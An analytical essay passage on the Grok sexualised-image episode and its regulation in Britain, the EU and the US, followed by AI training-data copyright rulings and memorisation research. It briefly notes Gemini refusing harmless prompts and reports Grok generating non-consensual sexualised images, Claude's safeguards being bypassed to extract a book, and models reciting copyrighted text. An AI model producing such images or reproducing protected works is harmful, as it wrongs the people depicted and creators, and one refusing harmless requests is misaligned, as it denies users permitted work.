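Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom judges whether a platform took suitable steps to assess the risk of illegal content, keep that content from users and remove it quickly. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

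The Act was written mainly for services where people share things with each other. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service. The Act's duties on illegal content do not apply when a chatbot makes a picture without searching the internet and its user cannot share the picture with other users of the service. They do apply once Grok's account posts the same picture on X. The Act also requires age checks for pornographic output, and Ofcom was considering a separate investigation of xAI on that point. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February.

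Digital Policy Alert also lists an audit in February and March, in which Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts. Ofcom had still made no finding by 14 October. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that it had dropped the part about children's access to pornography, at least for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on illegal content, and X would have a chance to respond to any provisional findings before a decision.

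Britain changed its criminal law faster. Sharing an intimate image, including an AI-generated one, without consent was already an offence. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been an offence to create or request such an image without consent, even if nobody else sees it.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none included an assessment of Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, but in August it added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which shows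 that a chatbot can come under these rules directly.

French prosecutors are also investigating. According to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites, they suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

In the United States, the pictures led to government investigations and litigation against xAI. Vergnolle cites allegations that the company trained its model on child sexual abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". The federal Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule helps people who have found a picture of themselves, but it does not stop a company from offering a tool that makes such pictures.

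### The EU's ban on the tools

The European Union has gone further with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act and contains a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban covers systems that make realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent to that particular use. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

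A provider breaks the rule if its system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A business or public body that uses someone else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

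Two features may weaken the ban. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, and these probably do not all expose "intimate parts". The maximum fine for small companies is the lower of the two amounts, so it is a weak deterrent for a nudification site with little declared income. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' operators had known the start date since July.

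Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced those it had. The existing rules gave the Commission a case against X. They are less useful against a small site that exists only to digitally undress people in images, because the strictest duties apply only to platforms with a very large audience. The ban closes that gap in law, though not necessarily in practice.

### Why a known fake can wrong the person in it

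Many of the people who saw Grok's pictures must have known they were fake, since users had asked for the changes in public. The case against the pictures therefore cannot depend on anyone being fooled. It can be put in four steps:

1. People are entitled to decide whether others may put their bodies or sexuality on display.
2. A realistic sexualised picture of a recognisable person puts that person on display in this way, even if the body is invented.
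3. The people in these pictures had not agreed to it.
4. Making and publishing the pictures therefore wronged them, unless there was some weightier justification.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise when the picture is real. For example, someone who publishes an ex-partner's intimate photographs wrongs her even though the photographs are accurate.

The second premise is more open to dispute, because the body in the pictures belongs to nobody and so nothing private has come to light. That makes the wrong different from a leak. But the users who uploaded a photograph of a classmate or an actress could have generated an invented woman instead. They wanted the classmate or the actress in particular, and she has to face the people who have seen the picture.

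Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that the sexualised images were made from ordinary photos posted online. Posting a photo allows people to look at it, and perhaps copy or mock it, but not to do whatever they like with the person's likeness. Consent to one use is not consent to another, so an influencer who posts swimwear pictures of herself has not agreed to strangers making more. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote under a picture of herself on 5 January. Children cannot give valid consent to a sexualised picture at all.

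A sexualised picture would wrong the woman in it even if every copy were labelled fake and everyone believed the label, because she would still be shown undressed to her colleagues. This wrong differs from deception, which gives viewers a false belief and which a clear label can prevent, and from defamation, which damages someone's reputation through a false claim of fact. A sexual deepfake that passes as real can involve all three wrongs, but a correction repairs only the deception and the defamation. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who negotiated the ban, also gave reasons that do not depend on truth. He said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps serve to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, "overwhelmingly women".

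The hardest case is a sexualised picture that its maker never shows to anyone. People have sexual thoughts about others without asking, and few would call that a violation of rights. A private picture resembles a fantasy in that its subject may never learn of it, but a picture can leak. This risk seems enough to justify refusing to make such pictures for strangers. It is less certain whether it also justifies prosecuting someone who kept one to himself, though British law now allows it. The answer is easier for sexualised images of children, which are illegal to possess in Britain even if they are artificial.

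### Is only the user responsible?

In its statement about "the same consequences", X treats Grok as a tool and the person who prompts it as the author. This view has some merit, because the user chooses the photograph and writes the request, and the company usually cannot know whether the person pictured agreed. People don't generally blame a camera maker when someone uses its camera to take photographs through a bedroom window.

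xAI, however, did more than a camera maker does, because its model made the pictures and its account posted them on its own network. Imran Ahmed, the head of the CCDH, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. xAI chose all three. It could have launched the editor without public posting, or limited it to users' pictures of themselves, although it would have had trouble checking that the pictures showed the user.

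xAI also decided how much to spend on prevention. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the *Washington Post*, which Vergnolle cites. Grok's account mostly stopped producing bikini pictures after the restriction of 14 January, so a filter was feasible, and xAI could have built and tested it before the launch.

xAI had reason to expect the problem. Nudification apps were already notorious, and according to TechSpot the company had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok in August 2025. Even if the volume was a surprise, the company knew that some users were abusing the feature by 5 January, when Ofcom contacted it. It left the feature open to everyone for at least three more days and to paying users until 14 January.

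None of this makes the users less guilty, because one party can bear more responsibility without another bearing less. The woman in an altered photograph has no chance to stop the picture, whereas a lawyer can check a chatbot's citations before filing them. Prosecution also deals with users one by one after the harm is done, while a change to the feature can prevent thousands of pictures at once.

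Apple and Google also had some responsibility. Engadget reported in January that both still offered Grok in their app stores, although their policies forbid such apps and they had removed similar ones from other developers. An open letter from 28 advocacy groups had asked them to act.

### Free expression and overblocking

Critics of such rules can object that filters cannot recognise consent. A company that faces a fine of 7% of its turnover will probably refuse every doubtful request, including those from swimwear shops, artists who work with nudes and adults who want pictures of themselves. Gemini's refusals of harmless prompts in 2024 show that a cautious setting can easily block too much.

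By the CCDH's estimate, about 3 million of Grok's pictures were sexualised and about 1.6 million were not. A filter that made the wrong decision on 1% of each group would have refused about 16,000 harmless requests and let through about 30,000 sexualised pictures. Real filters may make far more errors of both kinds, and some of the sexualised pictures were harmless too. But letting a harmful picture through is worse than refusing a harmless request, because a shop that cannot edit a swimwear photograph with Grok can use other software, while a schoolgirl cannot undo the circulation of her picture.

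The EU rule also exempts edits that do not expose more of a person's intimate parts or change the nature of a sexual act already shown, so a photographer can still correct the colours in a nude portrait.

Satire is the basis for a more serious objection, because mocking the powerful, sometimes crudely, is a well-established form of political speech. AI Forensics found public figures in 6% of Grok's pictures, and about a third of those were politicians. The ban covers only realistic sexual or intimate material, so it doesn't affect cartoons or clothed caricatures. But it has no exception for a realistic nude of a president, even one with a clear political point. This is a real but small loss of expression, because the same point rarely needs a realistic naked body. Much of the harm from an exception would also fall on women in politics. The CCDH's sample included a picture of Sweden's deputy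 prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini with white fluid on her head, which could easily be excused as satire.

People also disagree about who should have to prove consent. Semenzin, quoted by Tech Policy Press, wants the person who makes or shares a picture to show that the subject agreed, because a victim can hardly prove that she never did. This is reasonable as part of a company's duty to build safeguards, since the company can ask for confirmation before it makes the picture. It would be hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, where the prosecutor can usually call the victim to testify that she did not consent.

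The objection is strongest against blocking a whole platform. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, but it said in February that it was unlikely to do so routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. Blocking X would stop millions of people who never used Grok from posting there, whereas requiring X to disable or fix one image-editing feature would not affect their posts.

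## Artists' and writers' work in training data

Consent is also at issue when developers train models on books, songs and pictures. Like the women in Grok's pictures, who objected to the use of their likeness, artists and writers object to the use of their work, often to build products that compete with them. In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a trained model contains copies of such work, and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

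### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, sued Stability AI in London for using millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court judge Joanna Smith decided only a small part of the dispute because Getty had dropped its main claims shortly before closing submissions. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing pictures.

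The remaining copyright claim was about Stable Diffusion's weights, which people in Britain may have downloaded millions of times. British law restricts the import of an "infringing copy" of a work, which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights fit this definition, whether or not they contain any pictures, because the training that produces them involves copying the pictures and would have infringed copyright if done in Britain.

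Smith agreed that a purely electronic file could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied work. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's pictures, and Getty did not claim that they had.

An expert witness supported this by comparing the sizes of the training data and the model. LAION-5B, a collection used in training, takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early Stable Diffusion take up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. With five billion pictures in the collection, that is less than one byte per picture, which is too little to store a single letter. The weights therefore cannot contain a copy of every picture, but they could contain copies of some. At the collection's average file size, 3.44 gigabytes could hold nearly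 80,000 pictures if the weights held nothing else.

Getty won part of its trade mark claim because Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a version of Getty's watermark. On 16 December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal the copyright ruling (Chambers, *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*). Hersey's *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (2025) reports that each side had by then spent over £7 million. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

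Even if Getty won, the court would not decide whether developers may train on unlicensed pictures in Britain, because Getty withdrew that claim. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls this ironic. Britain gives developers less freedom to copy works for training than some other countries do, so developers train elsewhere, and British courts can't hear the complaint.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine authors. The songs included "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. Klos reports in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (2025) that the central question at the hearing was whether the models had memorised the lyrics.

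The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, since simple prompts were enough to make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of them. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court counted two reproductions, one inside the model and one in the answer to the user. It held OpenAI responsible for both because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, while the users had only asked for the lyrics.

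OpenAI relied on a European exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Lawyers describe the court's ruling on this exception differently. According to Meese, the exception covers copies made while assembling the training data but not the training itself. According to De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the ruling allows training under the exception as long as the model does not memorise protected works. The second interpretation would give developers much more freedom to train on such works.

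Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted GEMA an injunction and damages against OpenAI, but rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In a different case, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in a non-binding opinion in November 2026 that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

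### Why models memorise some works

During training, each picture or passage adjusts the model's weights slightly, and thousands of others pull them in different directions, so the model mostly learns what many examples have in common. But if the same picture appears hundreds of times, its adjustments add up, and the model can reduce its loss by learning that particular picture. The experts in the Getty case agreed that the main causes of memorisation are probably repetition and unusual items that share few patterns with the rest. Getty's watermark is an example of repetition, as it appears in the same form on many photographs.

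The same thing happens with text. The repetition that helps a model get Einstein's birthday right also lets it recite a hit song.

A model is likely to recite a long passage only if it gives each correct token a probability near 100%, because these probabilities multiply. At 50% per token, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 99%, it will do so about 60% of the time. Long exact matches are therefore very unlikely to be coincidences.

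Carlini and colleagues published the first well-known measurement of how much image generators copy their training data in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion and looked for near-exact copies of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. An automatic comparison found 94 copies, and a check by eye raised the total to 109, or about 0.03% of the targeted pictures. Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

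The rate for ordinary pictures is presumably far lower, though the search could also have missed some copies. Repetition was not the only cause, because Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures the researchers tried, and each of the three appeared only once in its training data. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from a smaller collection and trained a new model on it, the number of memorised pictures fell only from 1,280 to 986.

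Later work on books found much more copying, though the amount varied widely between books. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, measured the share of each book that a model had a better than even chance of reproducing in 50-token passages. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 42% for the first *Harry Potter* book but 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time. The model had not memorised most of the books they tested.

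Commercial chatbots have filters that block some copying but do not remove what the model has memorised. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of one *Harry Potter* book almost word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of it after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. These models are no longer the newest, and famous books are the easiest for a model to copy.

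### Whether the two rulings conflict

The courts' reasoning differs less than their results. Smith had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's pictures, whereas the Munich judges had evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. Smith required a copy to exist inside the model at some point, and a memorised song might well meet that test. She was also applying a different law, a rule about imported articles.

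It is harder to say what it means for a model's weights to "contain" a song. Nobody can read the lyrics in the weights, but a compressed music file has no readable notes either, and it still counts as a copy. The comparison works well for lyrics that a model reproduces in full after a simple request, but less well for a passage it produces once in a thousand attempts. Neither court had to set a limit between these cases.

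If memorisation is the test, famous creators benefit most. Grönemeyer can show that a model recites his song, but an illustrator whose drawings each appeared once in the training data will probably find no copy on which to base a complaint, even if the developer used all of them.

### Fair use in the United States

American courts have mostly asked whether training is "fair use", a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A table by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*, listed three decisions on AI training in July 2026. An appeals court has since upheld the third.

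| Case | Material used | Was it fair use? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books, to train Claude | Training yes, keeping a pirated library no | Settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books, to train Llama | Yes, on the evidence presented | Other claims heading for trial |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | Westlaw's case summaries, to train a search tool | No | Upheld on appeal in September 2026 |

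Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on books without a licence but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in US history, according to LexisNexis. The settlement covers roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each.

That sum settled piracy claims and does not set a price for training. Buying the same books at $20 a copy would have cost about $10 million, less than 1% of the settlement. Alsup's ruling thus gives developers a strong reason to buy the books they train on, but authors would receive only an ordinary royalty, or nothing if the copies were second-hand.

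Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but disagreed with Alsup about market harm. Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* explains that Alsup did not count competition from new, non-infringing AI text as harm under fair use, whereas Chhabria thought it could count but found that the authors suing Meta had not proved it. The law firm McDermott stresses that the order binds only 13 plaintiffs and that Chhabria expressly declined to call Meta's training lawful.

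In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the case decided on appeal, ROSS wanted to build a rival to the legal database Westlaw. Its contractors used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to write about 25,000 training memos. The ruling on infringement covers 2,243 of the headnotes. The court held that this was not fair use because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

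ROSS's tool showed users only passages from public court decisions, never the headnotes. A company can therefore lose even if its product reproduces none of its training material. But ROSS's system was not generative, and a general-purpose chatbot is a less direct substitute for any one book. The ruling also binds only federal trial courts in the Third Circuit, while the main cases against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are in New York and California.

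Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language.

Two pending cases involve generative AI more directly. On 21 October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments about Anthropic's use of song lyrics but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics as fair use, but nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. In the other case, newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI. The music industry has filed a brief there because its own lawsuits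 depend on the same question, according to Cooke's *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers* (2026).

### Consent

Training AI on people's work can be unfair to them even if it is legal. Most creators never agreed to it, and many published their work before anyone could have expected it. The usual reply is that people also learn from others' work without asking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that learning "by anyone" should stay free.

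The lack of consent from artists and writers is a valid objection to training AI on their work only if they are entitled to control that use. A novelist doesn't need permission from every author she has read, and authors can't stop critics or parodists from using their work, however much they dislike the result.

Artists and writers have a good claim when the developer had no right to the copy it used. A student who takes pirated books wrongs their authors no matter what she learns from them, and so does a company. This argument does not help an illustrator who posted her drawings on an open website. She can say she agreed to be studied by people, who need years to learn her style and can then draw only so many pictures. That is a fair account of what she agreed to, but her objection then depends on whether the model could harm her livelihood. She would have much less reason to object if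 a museum trained a model on her drawings to detect forgeries.

### Credit

Generated pictures and texts seldom include credits for the people whose work made them possible. Human artists and writers also leave out most of their influences, and nobody expects them to list every one, but by custom they give credit when a work draws recognisably on a particular source.

By that standard, a chatbot that recites the lyrics of "Männer" should name Grönemeyer, as a student would have to do to avoid plagiarism. Most output has no single source to credit. A picture of a dog on a beach may draw slightly on millions of photographs, and listing them all would not give any photographer meaningful recognition. Developers could still publish what they trained their models on, so that creators could check whether their work was included.

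Pictures "in the style of" a living illustrator are a harder case because no single drawing is the source. But the user typed her name, so the software could easily keep it with the picture. Human imitators owe her the same acknowledgement, so in this case the comparison with human learning supports the demand for credit.

### Competition

Suno, a music generator, said in court that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, as Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports. The streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by July 2026, up from about 50,000 the previous November. Musicians complain that companies used their recordings to produce their competition. (Uploads are not listeners, so these figures don't show how much income musicians lost.)

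Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce many competing works. Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching schoolchildren doesn't create a product that lets one person generate endless competing works in very little time.

Chhabria has the better argument. Free learning among people works partly because it is slow and because learners buy books, pay teachers and later add work that others can learn from. An illustrator who trains ten students gains ten rivals, each of whom needs to earn a living and charges accordingly. A model can serve millions of customers at almost no cost per picture. Customers do benefit from cheaper pictures, and less skilled writers get help, even if their stories become more alike.

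However, competition alone does not make the use of somebody's work wrong. A translator who loses her job to a model is just as badly off whether it was trained only on licensed texts or on pirated ones. The complaint is that it is unfair for a company to take a group's work, make money from it and leave that group poorer. This supports paying the group more clearly than it supports giving its members a right to forbid training.

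Collective payment fits the way training works, because a model would be ruined without artists' pictures but depends very little on any one artist's. The payments would be too small to replace a lost career. If developers paid $1 billion a year for five billion pictures, an illustrator with 1,000 of them would receive $200 a year, or 20 cents per picture.

### What has happened to creative workers' income

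Many creative workers report losing income or work to generative AI. For a University of Cambridge report, *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, Collett (2025) surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain, and 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such surveys, and freelancers seldom learn why a client stops hiring them.

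Studies of online job platforms come closer to isolating the effect of AI. They compare work that AI can do with work it can't, before and after a new tool appears.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), *Who Is AI Replacing?* | Postings for writing and coding against manual-intensive work, after ChatGPT | 21% fewer postings |
| The same study | Postings for image creation, after image generators | 17% fewer postings |
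| Teutloff and colleagues (2025), *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* | Demand for replaceable skills, including writing and translation, against the expected trend | 20–50% lower |
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) | Freelancers in exposed jobs such as writing, after ChatGPT | 5.2% lower monthly earnings |

These results are reasonably good evidence that AI reduced demand, because the drop came after the new tools appeared and was concentrated in the work they could replace. The comparison assumes that both kinds of work would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is uncertain for 2022 and 2023, when the pandemic boom in online work was ending. Postings also don't measure earnings, and the only study in the table that measured earnings found the smallest effect. Freelancers on these platforms do many small, routine jobs, so the figures may not apply to a novelist with a publisher or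 an illustrator with regular clients.

*Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares American regions where the use of Google Translate grew at different rates. Each extra percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translators' employment. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that the United States would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so machine competition affected translators earlier than other creative workers.

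Salaried workers may have been safer than freelancers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalism, to official pay records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024. Most Danish journalists have employers, who may adjust more slowly than a client choosing between a freelancer and a chatbot.

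None of these studies measures how much income creators lost because developers trained on their work without permission. Measuring this would require comparing the existing models with equally capable ones trained only on licensed or public-domain material. If creators would have lost the same commissions to those models, the lost income would be due to automation, and the unpaid licence fees would be a separate and probably much smaller loss.
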